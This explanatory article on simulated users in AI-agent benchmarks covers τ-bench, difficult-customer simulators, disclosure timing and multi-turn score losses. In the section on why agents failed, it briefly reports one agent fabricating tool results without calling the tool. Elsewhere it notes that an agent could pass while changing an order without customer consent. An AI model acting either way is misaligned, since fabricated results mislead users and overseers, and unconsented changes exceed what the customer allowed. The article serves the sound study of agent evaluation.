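# Simulated users in agent evaluation: settings for cooperation, information disclosure and preference clarity

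## How simulated users work in agent benchmarks

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a program that plays the customer's side of a conversation so that researchers can test an AI agent without recruiting people. The agent is a language model that talks with the user and acts through tools, such as the functions of a booking system. In many current benchmarks, the simulated user is also a language model, and it works from a written description of a customer and what that customer wants. This description and some rules of conduct determine how cooperative the simulated user is, how soon it gives its information and how clearly it states its preferences. Benchmark designers can change each of these settings, which may affect an agent's score.

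Agents need testing in conversation because people seldom put a whole request into one message. For example, a traveller might ask an agent for a flight to New York without mentioning a $300 limit, a dislike of night flights or a bag to check. An agent that books straight away may choose a New York flight that is over budget, leaves at night and doesn't include a checked bag.

### Why a language model plays the user

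*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) points out that older agent benchmarks often gave the agent a complete instruction at the start and let it work alone. A customer-service agent, however, has to collect facts over several turns, obtain permission and apply company rules that the customer has never read. Recorded dialogues cannot replace a simulated user, because each customer line answers what the original agent had just written. If the agent under test asks about baggage where the original asked about price, the next recorded line no longer fits.

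Real people can answer any question an agent asks, but they are expensive to recruit. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that it took 451 participants to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, three times each. Using a language model as the customer cost Yao and colleagues about $0.23 per retail task at the time, on top of $0.38 for the agent. They could also rerun the same simulated customer as often as they liked. The wording changes between runs but the underlying request stays the same, so researchers can test how reliably an agent handles that request.

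Dialogue researchers built simulated users before large language models existed, using hand-written rules or statistical models, often to train a dialogue system to choose its next move. Many of those programs worked from symbolic goals, such as a cuisine and a price range. A language model can instead work from a paragraph of ordinary English and produce open-ended replies.

### One episode, step by step

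τ-bench covers two kinds of customer service, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each domain has a database, a set of tools for reading and changing it, and a policy document that the agent must follow. One airline task, which Yao and colleagues print in full, concerns a customer much like the traveller above, though this one is leaving New York.

The episode starts from a task specification that the agent never sees. Part of it instructs the simulated user to play Mia Li, who wants a one-way economy flight to Seattle on May 20, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m. Mia Li prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and takes the cheapest option if there are several. Mia Li has three bags, does not want insurance, and wants to pay with two travel certificates or, if the airline accepts only one, with the larger certificate and a particular credit card. The simulated user is also told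 that Mia Li is "reactive to the agent" and volunteers nothing. The rest of the specification is the answer key, which gives the exact booking that the database should contain at the end.

The instruction is this detailed because it has to lead to exactly one correct booking. If it left the payment method open, the simulated user might pick a card in one run and a certificate in the next, and an agent that followed the user's request both times would fail one of the runs. So Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction, ran an agent against it, fixed the ambiguities they found and ran it again. As a result, simulated customers have complete, ranked preferences and a fallback for each, which real travellers often lack.

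The benchmark places the instruction in the simulator's system prompt, the text a language model receives before a conversation begins. At every turn, the simulator receives the conversation so far and writes the next customer message. It does not receive the agent's tool calls or their results.

Mia Li first asks for a flight from New York to Seattle. The agent asks for a user ID, then asks for the trip type, date, cabin, passengers and insurance in a single message, and the customer gives five short answers. The agent looks up the customer's profile, searches for direct flights, and offers the only two it finds, at 1 and 6 a.m. The customer then mentions the 11 o'clock limit for the first time. The agent searches again, finds routes through Atlanta, and offers the two that leave late enough. The customer chooses the cheaper one, at $255, and asks to pay with both certificates. Airline policy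 allows one per booking, so the agent proposes using the $250 certificate and charging $5 to the card. The customer agrees, and the agent calls the booking function, the only one of its four tool calls that changes the database. The simulator then outputs a fixed stop marker, which ends the episode.

A program then compares the final database with the answer key. The episode scores 1 if the two are identical and the agent's messages contain any facts the task requires, such as two sums of money the customer wanted to know in one retail task. Otherwise it scores 0. The course of the conversation doesn't affect the score. This check is fast and needs no human judge, but Yao and colleagues concede that a score of 1 may not guarantee good service, because an agent could still earn it after violating policy by changing an order without asking for consent.

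In Mia Li's episode, the agent got the number of bags right partly by luck. It never asked about luggage, and the simulated user, who answered only what was asked, never mentioned the three bags. The agent wrote three into its summary because a gold member in economy gets three free. The simulated user approved the summary, and the database matched the expected result. If the specification had called for one bag, the booking would have been correct only if the simulated user had noticed the error and corrected it.

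*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends this loop by adding a telecom domain in which the simulated user also has tools. For instance, the user can switch off airplane mode on a mock phone when the agent asks. In this domain, the benchmark checks whether the phone works at the end.

### Success rate and pass^k

The success rate is the share of conversations in which the agent reaches the outcome that the benchmark counts as correct. It says little about consistency, so Yao and colleagues introduced a second measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"): the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. The estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from all of them:

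pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If the agent serves the New York traveller four times and books correctly three times, its success rate is 3/4. Four attempts form six pairs, and both attempts succeeded in three of them, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. Pass^3 is 1/4, and pass^4 is zero. The older measure pass@k, common in tests of code generation, counts at least one success in *k* attempts as a pass, so this agent's pass@2 would be 1. That suits a programmer, who can run the code and discard the failures, but not a traveller, who is left with a wrong ticket when a booking fails.

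In the original experiments, the best agent, built on GPT-4o, had a success rate of about 61% on retail tasks and a pass^8 a little under 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, so it must have solved some tasks nearly always and others seldom. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0, which makes a model's output close to fixed, and the simulated user at temperature 1, which lets it vary. Much of the difference between attempts therefore probably came from the simulated user's wording.

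### What the default prompt already decides

A simulator prompt shapes the customer's conduct even when its writers did not plan to study it. The default τ-bench prompt, which *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reprints, consists of the task instruction and six rules. The simulator must write one line at a time. It must "not give away all the instruction at once" and should supply only what the current step needs. It must not invent facts, so if the agent asks for an order number that the instruction lacks, the customer does not remember it. The remaining rules require it to paraphrase the instruction, to sound natural and keep to any personality described there, and to output the stop marker once the goal is met.

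τ-bench's rule against giving everything away at once excludes customers who type the whole request into the first message. The rule is loose, though, because the simulator has to judge what the current step needs, and the instructions differ between tasks. One airline customer, Mia Li, speaks only when asked, another is described only as "concise", and a retail customer wants everything settled in one go. A single τ-bench score averages over all these customers.

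No rule covers cooperation, and by default a language model tends to play an agreeable customer, more agreeable than the real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The simulator must convey the same information in different words, but no rule requires it to hint, so in practice it tends to state things plainly.

Other work reuses these defaults. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating agent tasks, adopts the τ-bench rules almost word for word and adds refinements whose stated aim is progressive disclosure. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on building agents, has stricter guidelines that require the simulated customer to withhold a specific piece of information until the agent asks for it. Benchmarks with simulated customers can therefore place quite different demands on the agent.

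### Cooperation, disclosure and preference clarity

Three settings describe most of these differences. Cooperation is how much the simulated user's behavior helps or hinders the agent. Disclosure is when the user reveals information and what prompts them to do so. Preference clarity is whether the user states a preference or leaves the agent to infer it from hints, reactions or context.

| Setting | Value | The traveller to New York |
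|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Helpful | Answers questions and considers reasonable alternatives |
| | Demanding | Presses for extras, such as a free bag, while still working towards a booking |
| | Uncooperative | Insults the agent, wanders off the subject or refuses to answer |
| Disclosure | Upfront | Puts the price limit, the night flights and the bag into the first message |
| | Gradual | Adds one of these per message, whatever the agent asks |
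| | Reactive | Mentions the bag when the agent asks about luggage, and night flights when the agent offers one |
| Preference clarity | Explicit | Rules out night flights in so many words |
| | Implicit | Remarks that sleeping on planes never works |

The settings can vary independently. A simulated traveller may be warm and patient but never tell the agent more about what they want than a remark about sleeping on planes. A hostile traveller may open with an insult but give the price limit, the acceptable hours and the number of bags in the same message, so the agent has everything it needs after one turn.

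*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* relies on this separation. Its simulated users can be impatient, digress, or ask for services that do not exist, but a second model tracks which facts the user has conveyed, and the experimenters reran any conversation in which one was missing. This condition, which they call goal alignment, requires the user to pass on everything in the specification, so a failure cannot come from information that the agent never received. Mia Li's successful episode would probably not have met it, since the customer only agreed to the bags. The separation is less clear for another of the simulated behaviours, the incomplete utterance, which involves both manner and clarity.

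Other designs isolate disclosure or clarity. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests how agents cope with different kinds of user preference. Its simulator prompt contains the goal, the preferences and, separately, rules for when to reveal them. In *PrefIx* (2026), each simulated user has a preference about how the agent should work, such as at a fast pace, and must reveal it through the conversation without naming it.

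Reactive disclosure and implicit preference are easy to confuse because both can leave the agent without a plain statement, but they call for different skills. If a reactive traveller speaks plainly, the agent can learn about the bag by asking about luggage. A traveller with an implicit preference may already have said all there is to say, and another question may bring only another hint, so the agent has to work out what the remark about sleep means for a departure at 11 at night.

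Task difficulty is also separate from user behaviour, since a return leg and a second passenger make the New York booking harder however the traveller behaves. Barres and colleagues used the number of faults to repair as a rough measure of difficulty in their telecom tasks. They also ran the tasks with no user, giving the agent every tool. When the same models, from the spring of 2025, had to guide a simulated customer, pass^1 fell by around 20%. The repairs were the same, so the drop came from having to work through the customer.

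A persona describes a simulated user's character, manner or circumstances, and a demographic persona gives details such as age, country or occupation. A persona may affect the user's conduct, but only through how the model predicts such a person would talk. Telling the simulator that the traveller is a retired teacher of seventy does not determine whether the traveller volunteers the price limit. Some lines that look like persona details do determine this, such as "reactive to the agent" in Mia Li's instruction. Barres and colleagues randomly assigned each of their telecom tasks an "easy" persona, a "hard" persona or none. The hard persona is a customer with little technical knowledge, who could be friendly and entirely forthcoming but still not know where to find the phone's network settings.

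## Helpful, demanding and uncooperative users

A transcript shows what a customer did, but not how willing they were to cooperate. Most of what a simulator can vary falls under five kinds of conduct: waiting when a request takes time or fails, keeping to the subject, asking for things the agent can provide, sending complete messages, and answering questions. The traveller to New York could handle each in a helpful, demanding or uncooperative way.

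| Conduct | Helpful | Demanding | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | Waits through a failed search | Urges the agent to hurry | Insults the agent or threatens to sue |
| Staying on topic | Talks about the flight | Keeps returning to a delay on an earlier trip | Chats about restaurants in every message |
| Feasible requests | Asks for what the airline offers | Asks for a free bag but accepts a refusal | Insists on the free bag after several refusals |
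| Complete messages | Writes whole sentences | Writes tersely but gives the facts | Sends half a sentence |
| Answering questions | Answers | Answers with a complaint | Ignores the question |

The same customer can fall in different columns on different rows, since someone who types in fragments may also be very patient. Users can also hinder an agent without any ill will. For example, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) rewrites a τ-bench retail customer, originally described only as "shy, rigid", as someone typing with one hand on a crowded subway train.

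### How benchmarks divide the scale

Benchmark designers have not settled on common names for these levels. *SAGE* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), in which agents must follow a company's service procedure, uses a three-step scale close to helpful, demanding and uncooperative. A "zero-adversarial" customer is friendly and makes a clear request that the agent can fulfil. A "weak-adversarial" customer brings a complication, such as an unpaid bill, or criticises the service without hostility. A "strong-adversarial" customer is angry or in an emergency and demands an immediate solution.

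Across 27 language models, agents remained polite but followed the procedure less accurately as customers became more adversarial, while ratings for conversational quality hardly changed. The models' scores were similar with cooperative customers but differed more with hostile ones, so a benchmark that uses only cooperative customers may hide differences between agents. Some of the decline in accuracy may come from harder procedures, because the customer levels also differ in circumstances that change what the agent should do, such as an unpaid bill or a safety hazard.

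Other designs use similar labels for different traits. In *Testing the Testers* (2025), which compares platforms for testing voice agents, the "demanding" customer is Olivia, who is blunt, quick to anger and pushes for an immediate resolution. The label describes Olivia's temper more than the requests. *EgoBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, has a static mode and two dynamic modes, easy and hard. The modes change both how much the user reveals and how difficult the user is, so either could explain a lower score in the hard mode.

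*COMPASS* (2025), a benchmark on planning under constraints, sets simulated users' trust in the agent separately from their ability to notice mistakes. Four-fifths of the users trust the agent's suggestions, and the rest ask it to verify them. Some users reliably notice when a suggestion breaks one of their requirements, while others often overlook it. A trusting user who overlooks mistakes is pleasant to deal with but may approve a wrong booking.

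Cooperation can also depend on how the agent behaves. The simulator in *Interacting with Non-Cooperative User* (2022) calculates the user's satisfaction from how much the user likes the topics discussed so far. The user responds to whatever topic the agent raises while satisfaction is above one threshold, starts bringing up other topics when it falls below that threshold, and leaves when it falls below a second, lower one. A more tolerant user accepts more dissatisfaction before changing topics or leaving.

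### Cooperativeness in conversational search

Researchers encountered the problem of user cooperation in conversational search, where a search engine asks questions to clarify a query, before tool-using agents became common. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes CoSearcher, a simulator that Salle and colleagues built in 2021. CoSearcher represents cooperativeness as a number from 0 to 1. When the search engine guesses wrong, an uncooperative user says only "No", while a cooperative one also says what they are looking for. A separate patience setting determines how many turns the user will tolerate.

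The datasets of human answers had no such setting. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *An In-depth Investigation of User Response Simulation for Conversational Search* that its absence distorted evaluation. They trained a small language model to answer clarifying questions as a user would, then compared its answers with those of human crowd workers by counting shared words. They read all 360 answers that scored very low on one dataset.

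In 112 cases, or 31.1%, the simulated answer was reasonable but gave either more or less information than the human one. In one search about registering for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, the search engine asked whether the user wanted San Antonio airport. The human answered "No", while the simulator answered no and explained about the exam. Both answers fit the user's intent, but the simulator received a low score because they share so few words.

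Wang and colleagues then separated human answers of fewer than three words from longer ones, and trained and tested a simulator on each group. The number of low-scoring answers fell to 250, and mismatched cooperativeness accounted for only 2.4% of them. This split requires knowing the human answer in advance, so it corrects the evaluation but can't predict how forthcoming a new user will be.

The same researchers read 100 answers from GPT-4 and found that none was just a yes or no. When asked which medium a newspaper should be in, a human wrote "I don't understand", whereas GPT-4 replied that either a physical or digital format would do. Wang and colleagues warn that a search engine trained with such a user could learn that the quality of its questions doesn't matter, because every question gets a good answer. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls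 the tendency of language models to play overly cooperative users "benevolence bias".

### Difficult customers who still provide the facts

Instructing the simulator to be difficult may not overcome this bias, or it may make the simulator argue so much that it never mentions the travel date. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues address both problems by adding language-model modules around the simulator. They start with the default τ-bench simulator, run on GPT-4.1-mini.

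A tracker divides the customer's goal into pieces of information. For example, one τ-bench customer wants to fly from Atlanta to Philadelphia a day later than booked, on the cheapest economy flight. The pieces are the customer's ID, the route, the new day, the type of fare and the method of refund. After every customer message, the tracker marks the pieces that the message conveyed. If the simulator tries to end the conversation while some are still unmarked, another module adds them to the message and the conversation continues.

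A separate ending check is meant to keep the simulated customer from ending the episode too early. In one example, the agent asked for permission to book a flight, and the customer said yes and output the stop marker in the same message, which would have ended the episode before the agent could make the booking. The check removes the stop marker unless the customer is only thanking the agent or breaking off in anger.

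With these safeguards in place, Shim and colleagues added four behaviours drawn from marketing research on difficult customers and from records of people talking to chatbots. They left out physical abuse and fraud, which don't fit the setting, and toxic content for ethical reasons.

For unavailable requests, a language model reads the customer's goal and the agent's tool list, then writes three extra requests that the tools cannot satisfy. Examples include a special meal on a flight, a pet-friendly guesthouse and a train with wheelchair access. The simulator receives them as conditions to include "if the agent is able to fulfill them". The correct final database therefore stays the same, and the agent must decline the extra requests and complete the original task.

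The module for tangents picks a random persona from a large collection and writes a remark that persona might make. The remark can be a factual question, a request for an opinion, an opinion or a plain statement. Another module merges it with the customer's ordinary message. According to the conference slides by Shim and colleagues, this happens with every customer message. The customer complains if the agent ignores the remark, but any kind of apology counts as a response.

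An impatient customer becomes more likely to have an outburst when the agent says that it cannot do something, or when the task remains unfinished after the tracker shows that the customer has provided everything. When an outburst occurs, the module randomly chooses abuse, a threat (such as legal action or a public complaint) or an urgent demand to hurry, and the prompt specifies one of three levels of anger. From then on, another module rewrites every customer message in a dry, sarcastic tone without changing the facts.

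This rule makes the customer harsher than the label "impatient" suggests. An agent can trigger the delay rule by asking for the confirmation its policy requires, because the customer has already supplied all the facts. The customer also stays sarcastic to the end, even if the agent solves the problem in the next message.

Some incomplete messages are extremely brief, such as "Book train, 2" to reserve seats for two people. A language model writes these by imitating fragments that real people sent to chatbots. Other messages break off at a random point, as if the customer had pressed send too early. The tracker treats anything after the break as unsent, so the customer has to provide it later.

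This scheme leaves out one of the five kinds of conduct in the first table, refusing to answer. A customer who never reveals the travel date makes the task impossible, which the tracker is meant to prevent. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator on 13 behaviours, including failing to cooperate with clarifying questions and gradually changing the goal. It requires that users withhold only information they have.

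### What happened to the success rates

Shim and colleagues tested five agents on 157 scenarios from τ-bench and 89 from MultiWOZ, a 2018 collection of dialogues about travel in Cambridge. They built a working database and tools for the MultiWOZ scenarios. Each agent attempted each scenario four times with every kind of customer, so each success rate is based on 628 τ-bench or 356 MultiWOZ conversations. An agent succeeded if the final database exactly matched the correct one. The table gives the success rates in percent.

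| Agent | Benchmark | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Tangents | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | MultiWOZ | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| | τ-bench | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | MultiWOZ | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| | τ-bench | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235b | MultiWOZ | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
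| | τ-bench | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30b | MultiWOZ | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| | τ-bench | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | MultiWOZ | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| | τ-bench | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Tangents lowered agents' success rates the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to their rates with cooperative customers. Incomplete messages lowered them by about 18%, unavailable requests by 12% and impatience by 11%. On τ-bench, all five agents scored lowest with tangents. The pattern is less regular on MultiWOZ, where incomplete messages hurt GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-30b the most, and impatience hurt Llama the most.

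Differences of two or three points may be due to chance, given the number of conversations. These include the two cases in which an agent did better with a difficult customer and some of GPT-4.1-mini's small losses. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much a difficult customer would lower a current leading agent's score.

Shim and colleagues also removed the τ-bench tool that lets an agent transfer a customer to a human, because agents used it far more often with difficult customers. In an earlier experiment with 240 conversations for each kind of customer, GPT-4.1-mini transferred 17 cooperative customers, 58 who asked for something unavailable and 87 who were impatient. The researchers also dropped the eight scenarios in which a transfer is the right answer. These changes show whether agents can finish the task themselves.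 Many real agents can transfer customers, however, and handing a furious customer to human staff might be sensible.

### Why the agents failed

When customers asked for something unavailable, several agents kept looking for a tool that didn't exist. MultiWOZ agents have to call functions to read their tools' documentation, and some fetched pages they had already read. GPT-4.1-mini made 0.57 of these repeated calls per conversation, up from 0.02 with cooperative customers, and Llama's rose from 1.29 to 1.91. Repetition alone seems to do little harm, though, since GPT-4.1-mini lost only 3.4 points.

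Qwen3-235b rarely repeated calls but made up tool results without calling the tool. This happened 1.13 times per MultiWOZ conversation, compared with 0.33 with cooperative customers, and its success rate fell by 15 points. The smaller Qwen3-30b neither repeated calls nor made up results, and its success rate fell by about one point.

Simulated users who went off topic often ended the conversation without a booking. A MultiWOZ conversation can require more than one booking, such as a train and a restaurant, and the researchers counted each missing booking separately. For Qwen3-235b, missing bookings rose from 59 to 189. On τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini omitted a required database change in 243 cases, up from 176. GPT-4.1-nano received the most complaints for ignoring users' remarks, and each complaint added another message for it to handle.

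Agents apologised much more often to impatient customers. On MultiWOZ, the share of Qwen3-30b's messages containing an apology rose from 3% to 25%. Shim and colleagues argue that apologies use up the agent's limited steps, delay the task and make the customer angrier, so models that apologise more lose more points. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-4.1-nano apologised most on MultiWOZ, in 36% of its messages, yet its success rate didn't fall there. Qwen3-235b apologised slightly less often than GPT-4.1-mini but lost four times as many points.

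Incomplete messages led agents to guess how their tools worked. On MultiWOZ, Qwen3-30b used parameter names that don't exist in the documentation 6.44 times per conversation when messages were incomplete, compared with 4.78 times when customers were cooperative. Such errors almost never occurred on τ-bench, where the agent has the complete documentation from the start. This may explain why GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-30b performed worse with incomplete messages only on MultiWOZ. It doesn't explain the results for Llama, whose success rate fell by about a quarter on τ-bench as well.

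### How much of the loss comes from the step limit

Each agent could take up to 30 steps per conversation and failed if it ran out. A step is one round of reasoning followed by either a tool call or a message to the customer. The limit matters most when customers go off on tangents, because they chat in every message and complain when ignored, which creates extra work for the agent. GPT-4.1-nano ran out of steps in 15% of MultiWOZ conversations with cooperative customers and in 44% of those with customers who went off on tangents.

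To check this, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3-30b, the two weakest agents, 50 steps on MultiWOZ. Qwen3-30b's success rate rose from 27.2% to 34.6% with tangents and from 26.1% to 34.3% with incomplete messages. Its success rate with cooperative customers stayed at about 48%, so the extra steps closed nearly two-fifths of the gap in each case. For GPT-4.1-nano, the loss from tangents shrank from about 14 points to 10.

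The gap persists whatever the step limit, but it changes more than Shim and colleagues suggest when they call its levels comparable. Many of the conversations that ran out of steps would have failed anyway, but a substantial minority needed only more steps. The 50-step test also left out τ-bench and the stronger agents. On τ-bench, tangents lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by six points and raised the share of its conversations that hit the limit from 1% to 6%, so a higher limit might have removed much of that loss.

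### Two behaviours at once

GPT-4.1-mini handled each behaviour well alone but did worse with pairs. On MultiWOZ, its score stayed at or above 88% with any single behaviour but fell to 76.1% when users combined tangents with incomplete messages. That pair lowered the score by about 17 points, while the separate losses add up to 8. On both MultiWOZ and τ-bench, five of the six possible pairs lowered the score by more than the two separate losses combined. The exception on both was tangents paired with unavailable requests.

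The largest losses came from combinations that the researchers consider unlikely. Tangents with incomplete messages produced the lowest MultiWOZ score, though the researchers note that incomplete messages arise in typed communication, while tangents are more likely in online posts or face to face. Tangents with impatience produced the lowest τ-bench score, 33.8%, though they note that an impatient customer wants fast service, which tangents delay. More plausible pairs also lowered scores. For example, incomplete messages from an impatient customer brought GPT-4.1-mini down to 80.1% on MultiWOZ.

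The same pairs were also used to compare the modules with a simpler simulator that relies only on a prompt describing the behaviours. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini scored 92.4% with the prompt-only version of the impatient customer who sends incomplete messages, almost the same as with a cooperative customer. The prompt-only customers were easier than the module-based ones in five of the six pairs. The two simulators conveyed all the necessary facts on the first attempt about equally often, so the modules did not make the task harder by withholding information.

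Nine people compared dialogues from the two simulators to test whether the more difficult simulated customer was also more realistic. Three people judged each pair, choosing the dialogue that simulated the named behaviour more realistically. They preferred the version with modules in all comparisons of incomplete messages, 83.3% of those on impatience, 70% on unavailable requests and 66.7% on tangents. Because the judges knew which behaviour to look for, they may have favoured the dialogue that made it more obvious. They also compared the simulators only with each other, and no real customers took part.

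The effect of difficult users also depends on the kind of task. Shim and colleagues adapted their simulator to MINT, a benchmark in which the user comments on the agent's attempts to solve a problem, so the agent has no booking to forget. On MINT's general-knowledge questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 50.6% to 54.1% with difficult users and 52.3% with cooperative ones.

### Agents trained only on cooperative customers

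Companies often fine-tune a small model (train it further on examples of their own task) because it is cheaper to run than a large one. Shim and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and a cooperative simulated customer. Their success rates with cooperative customers rose from mostly below 4% to above 90%.

The gains carried over unevenly. Qwen2.5-3b reached 91.6% with cooperative customers but 73.0% with incomplete messages and 61.2% with unavailable requests. It also refetched documentation 1.86 times per conversation when a request was unavailable, compared with 0.07 times with cooperative customers. Its training conversations came from customers whose requests the agent could fulfil, so it had little chance to learn how to refuse.

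The researchers then trained the same model on an equal number of conversations, 60% of them with difficult customers. Success with unavailable requests rose to 85.7%, and success with cooperative customers rose slightly, to 93.5%. Doubling the share of incomplete messages raised success with those messages from 78.4% to 82.3%, but small losses elsewhere left the average almost unchanged. The same simulator produced both the training conversations and the test customers, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the difficult behavior it generates.

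## Information given at once or over several turns

Shim and colleagues built difficult simulated customers that had to disclose every fact eventually, but the simulator determined when. Upfront and gradual disclosure instead fix the timing in advance, regardless of what the agent asks.

If a simulated traveller to New York states every requirement in the first message, the agent can look for all of them in its first search. With gradual disclosure, the traveller first asks only for a flight to New York, then gives the $300 limit in the second message, rules out night flights in the third and mentions the bag in the fourth. By then the agent may have offered a flight for $340, a cheaper one at 11 p.m. and a morning one whose fare excludes luggage. If the agent asks about bags after the first message, the traveller still gives the price limit next. Gradual disclosure therefore tests whether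 an agent can revise its work, but asking good questions does not help the agent.

In *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated users give programming work to agents, the user gives the original description at the start in 47 of the 231 tasks and releases it in predetermined stages in 64. The two groups come from different collections of tasks, so a difference in their scores could reflect the tasks rather than the timing. Isolating the effect of timing requires running the same task both ways.

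### Splitting one instruction into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions from existing tests, either all at once or over several turns. One is a school maths problem in which Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes.

A language model first split each instruction into separate pieces, and the researchers dropped any instruction with fewer than three pieces. The model then rewrote each piece as a short message, called a shard, that makes sense without the others. The first shard always states the overall goal, which in this example is to find how long Jay needs to get ready for the snowball fight, and the rest can come in any order.

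To check that no information was lost, the researchers ran each problem ten times with the original text, ten times with all the shards as a bulleted list in one message, and ten times with that list shuffled. They kept a problem only if the score with each list was at least 80% of the score with the original text. Two of the researchers then reviewed every remaining instruction by hand.

The bulleted list is also the control in the main experiment. It has the same wording as the conversation that gives the information in pieces but arrives all at once, so the rewriting cannot explain a difference between the two.

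In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn. It chooses the shard that best fits the model's last reply, so the order partly depends on the model. For example, if the model asks about melting, the user may reveal the fact about melting. Nobody tells the model that more information is coming. If it answers as soon as it has Jay's speed and target, it will say three hours. The right answer is five, because Jay loses eight snowballs an hour to melting and so gains only 12 an hour.

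The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the shards run out, and the model is scored on its best answer. This favours the multi-turn setting, because the model may get several tries there but gets only one when all the information comes in a single message.

### How far the scores fell

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 conversations. The models wrote Python functions, database queries, tool calls, solutions to maths problems, captions for tables and summaries of documents. Every model scored lower on every task when the instruction came in pieces over several turns. On average, the models lost 39% of their score with the original instruction. When they received all the pieces at once in a bulleted list, they kept 95.1% of it, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

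The loss varies between tasks, as in the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest scores on the original instructions. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | Original instruction | Bulleted list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Tool calls | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Maths problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
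| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Document summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The tool-call task is the closest to an agent's work, although the model only writes the calls and doesn't receive their results. Laban and colleagues also describe an overall fall from 90% to 65%. Those figures don't match their detailed results, in which scores with the original instruction average about 66 across the six tasks.

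A seventh task, translation from German, showed no such loss. The user supplied two sentences per turn, and GPT-4o did slightly better this way than when it received the whole document at once. A new sentence doesn't change the earlier translations, whereas the fact about melting changes Jay's entire answer. The detail about the traveller's bag can also change the answer, because it can rule out a fare the agent has already found.

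Laban and colleagues also divided each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, because giving one small fact per message may seem unnatural. The gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs grew from 19 points with a single message to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. They conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are two, but for GPT-4o the rise from 49 to 71 points is considerable.

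### Lower ability or lower reliability

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer solve some problems, or that it solves the same problems less often. Laban and colleagues distinguish these cases by running every problem ten times. A model's aptitude on a problem is its 90th-percentile score, roughly what it achieves in its best runs. Its unreliability is the difference between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores.

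If a model solves Jay's problem in all ten runs when given the full text, but in only six when given the pieces, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. If it never solves the problem when given the pieces, its aptitude falls to 0 and its unreliability stays at 0. On average across all models and tasks, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points.

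Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly become unreliable. This conclusion depends partly on how aptitude is measured, because on tasks marked right or wrong, a model that drops from ten successes to two still has an aptitude of 100. The small loss of aptitude shows that models can still solve most of the problems occasionally, which is of little use to someone who needs to book a single trip.

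When the instruction was disclosed over several turns, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0, compared with 3 when the model received the full instruction at once. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. For the same reason, gradual disclosure should lower pass^k, which requires success in every attempt, more than it lowers the ordinary success rate.

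### Newer models

The original scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. Laban's team later repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The Decoder describes the 33% loss as relative to the bulleted list. Measured that way, the original loss was about 36%, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

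Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same collection of 627 instructions on five models and scored only the final answer. Giving the instruction in pieces lowered the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Luna's drop was about 30% smaller than that of GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Grok scored highest with full instructions but did not have the smallest drop, so a ranking based on users who give all the information at once may not hold for users who give it gradually.

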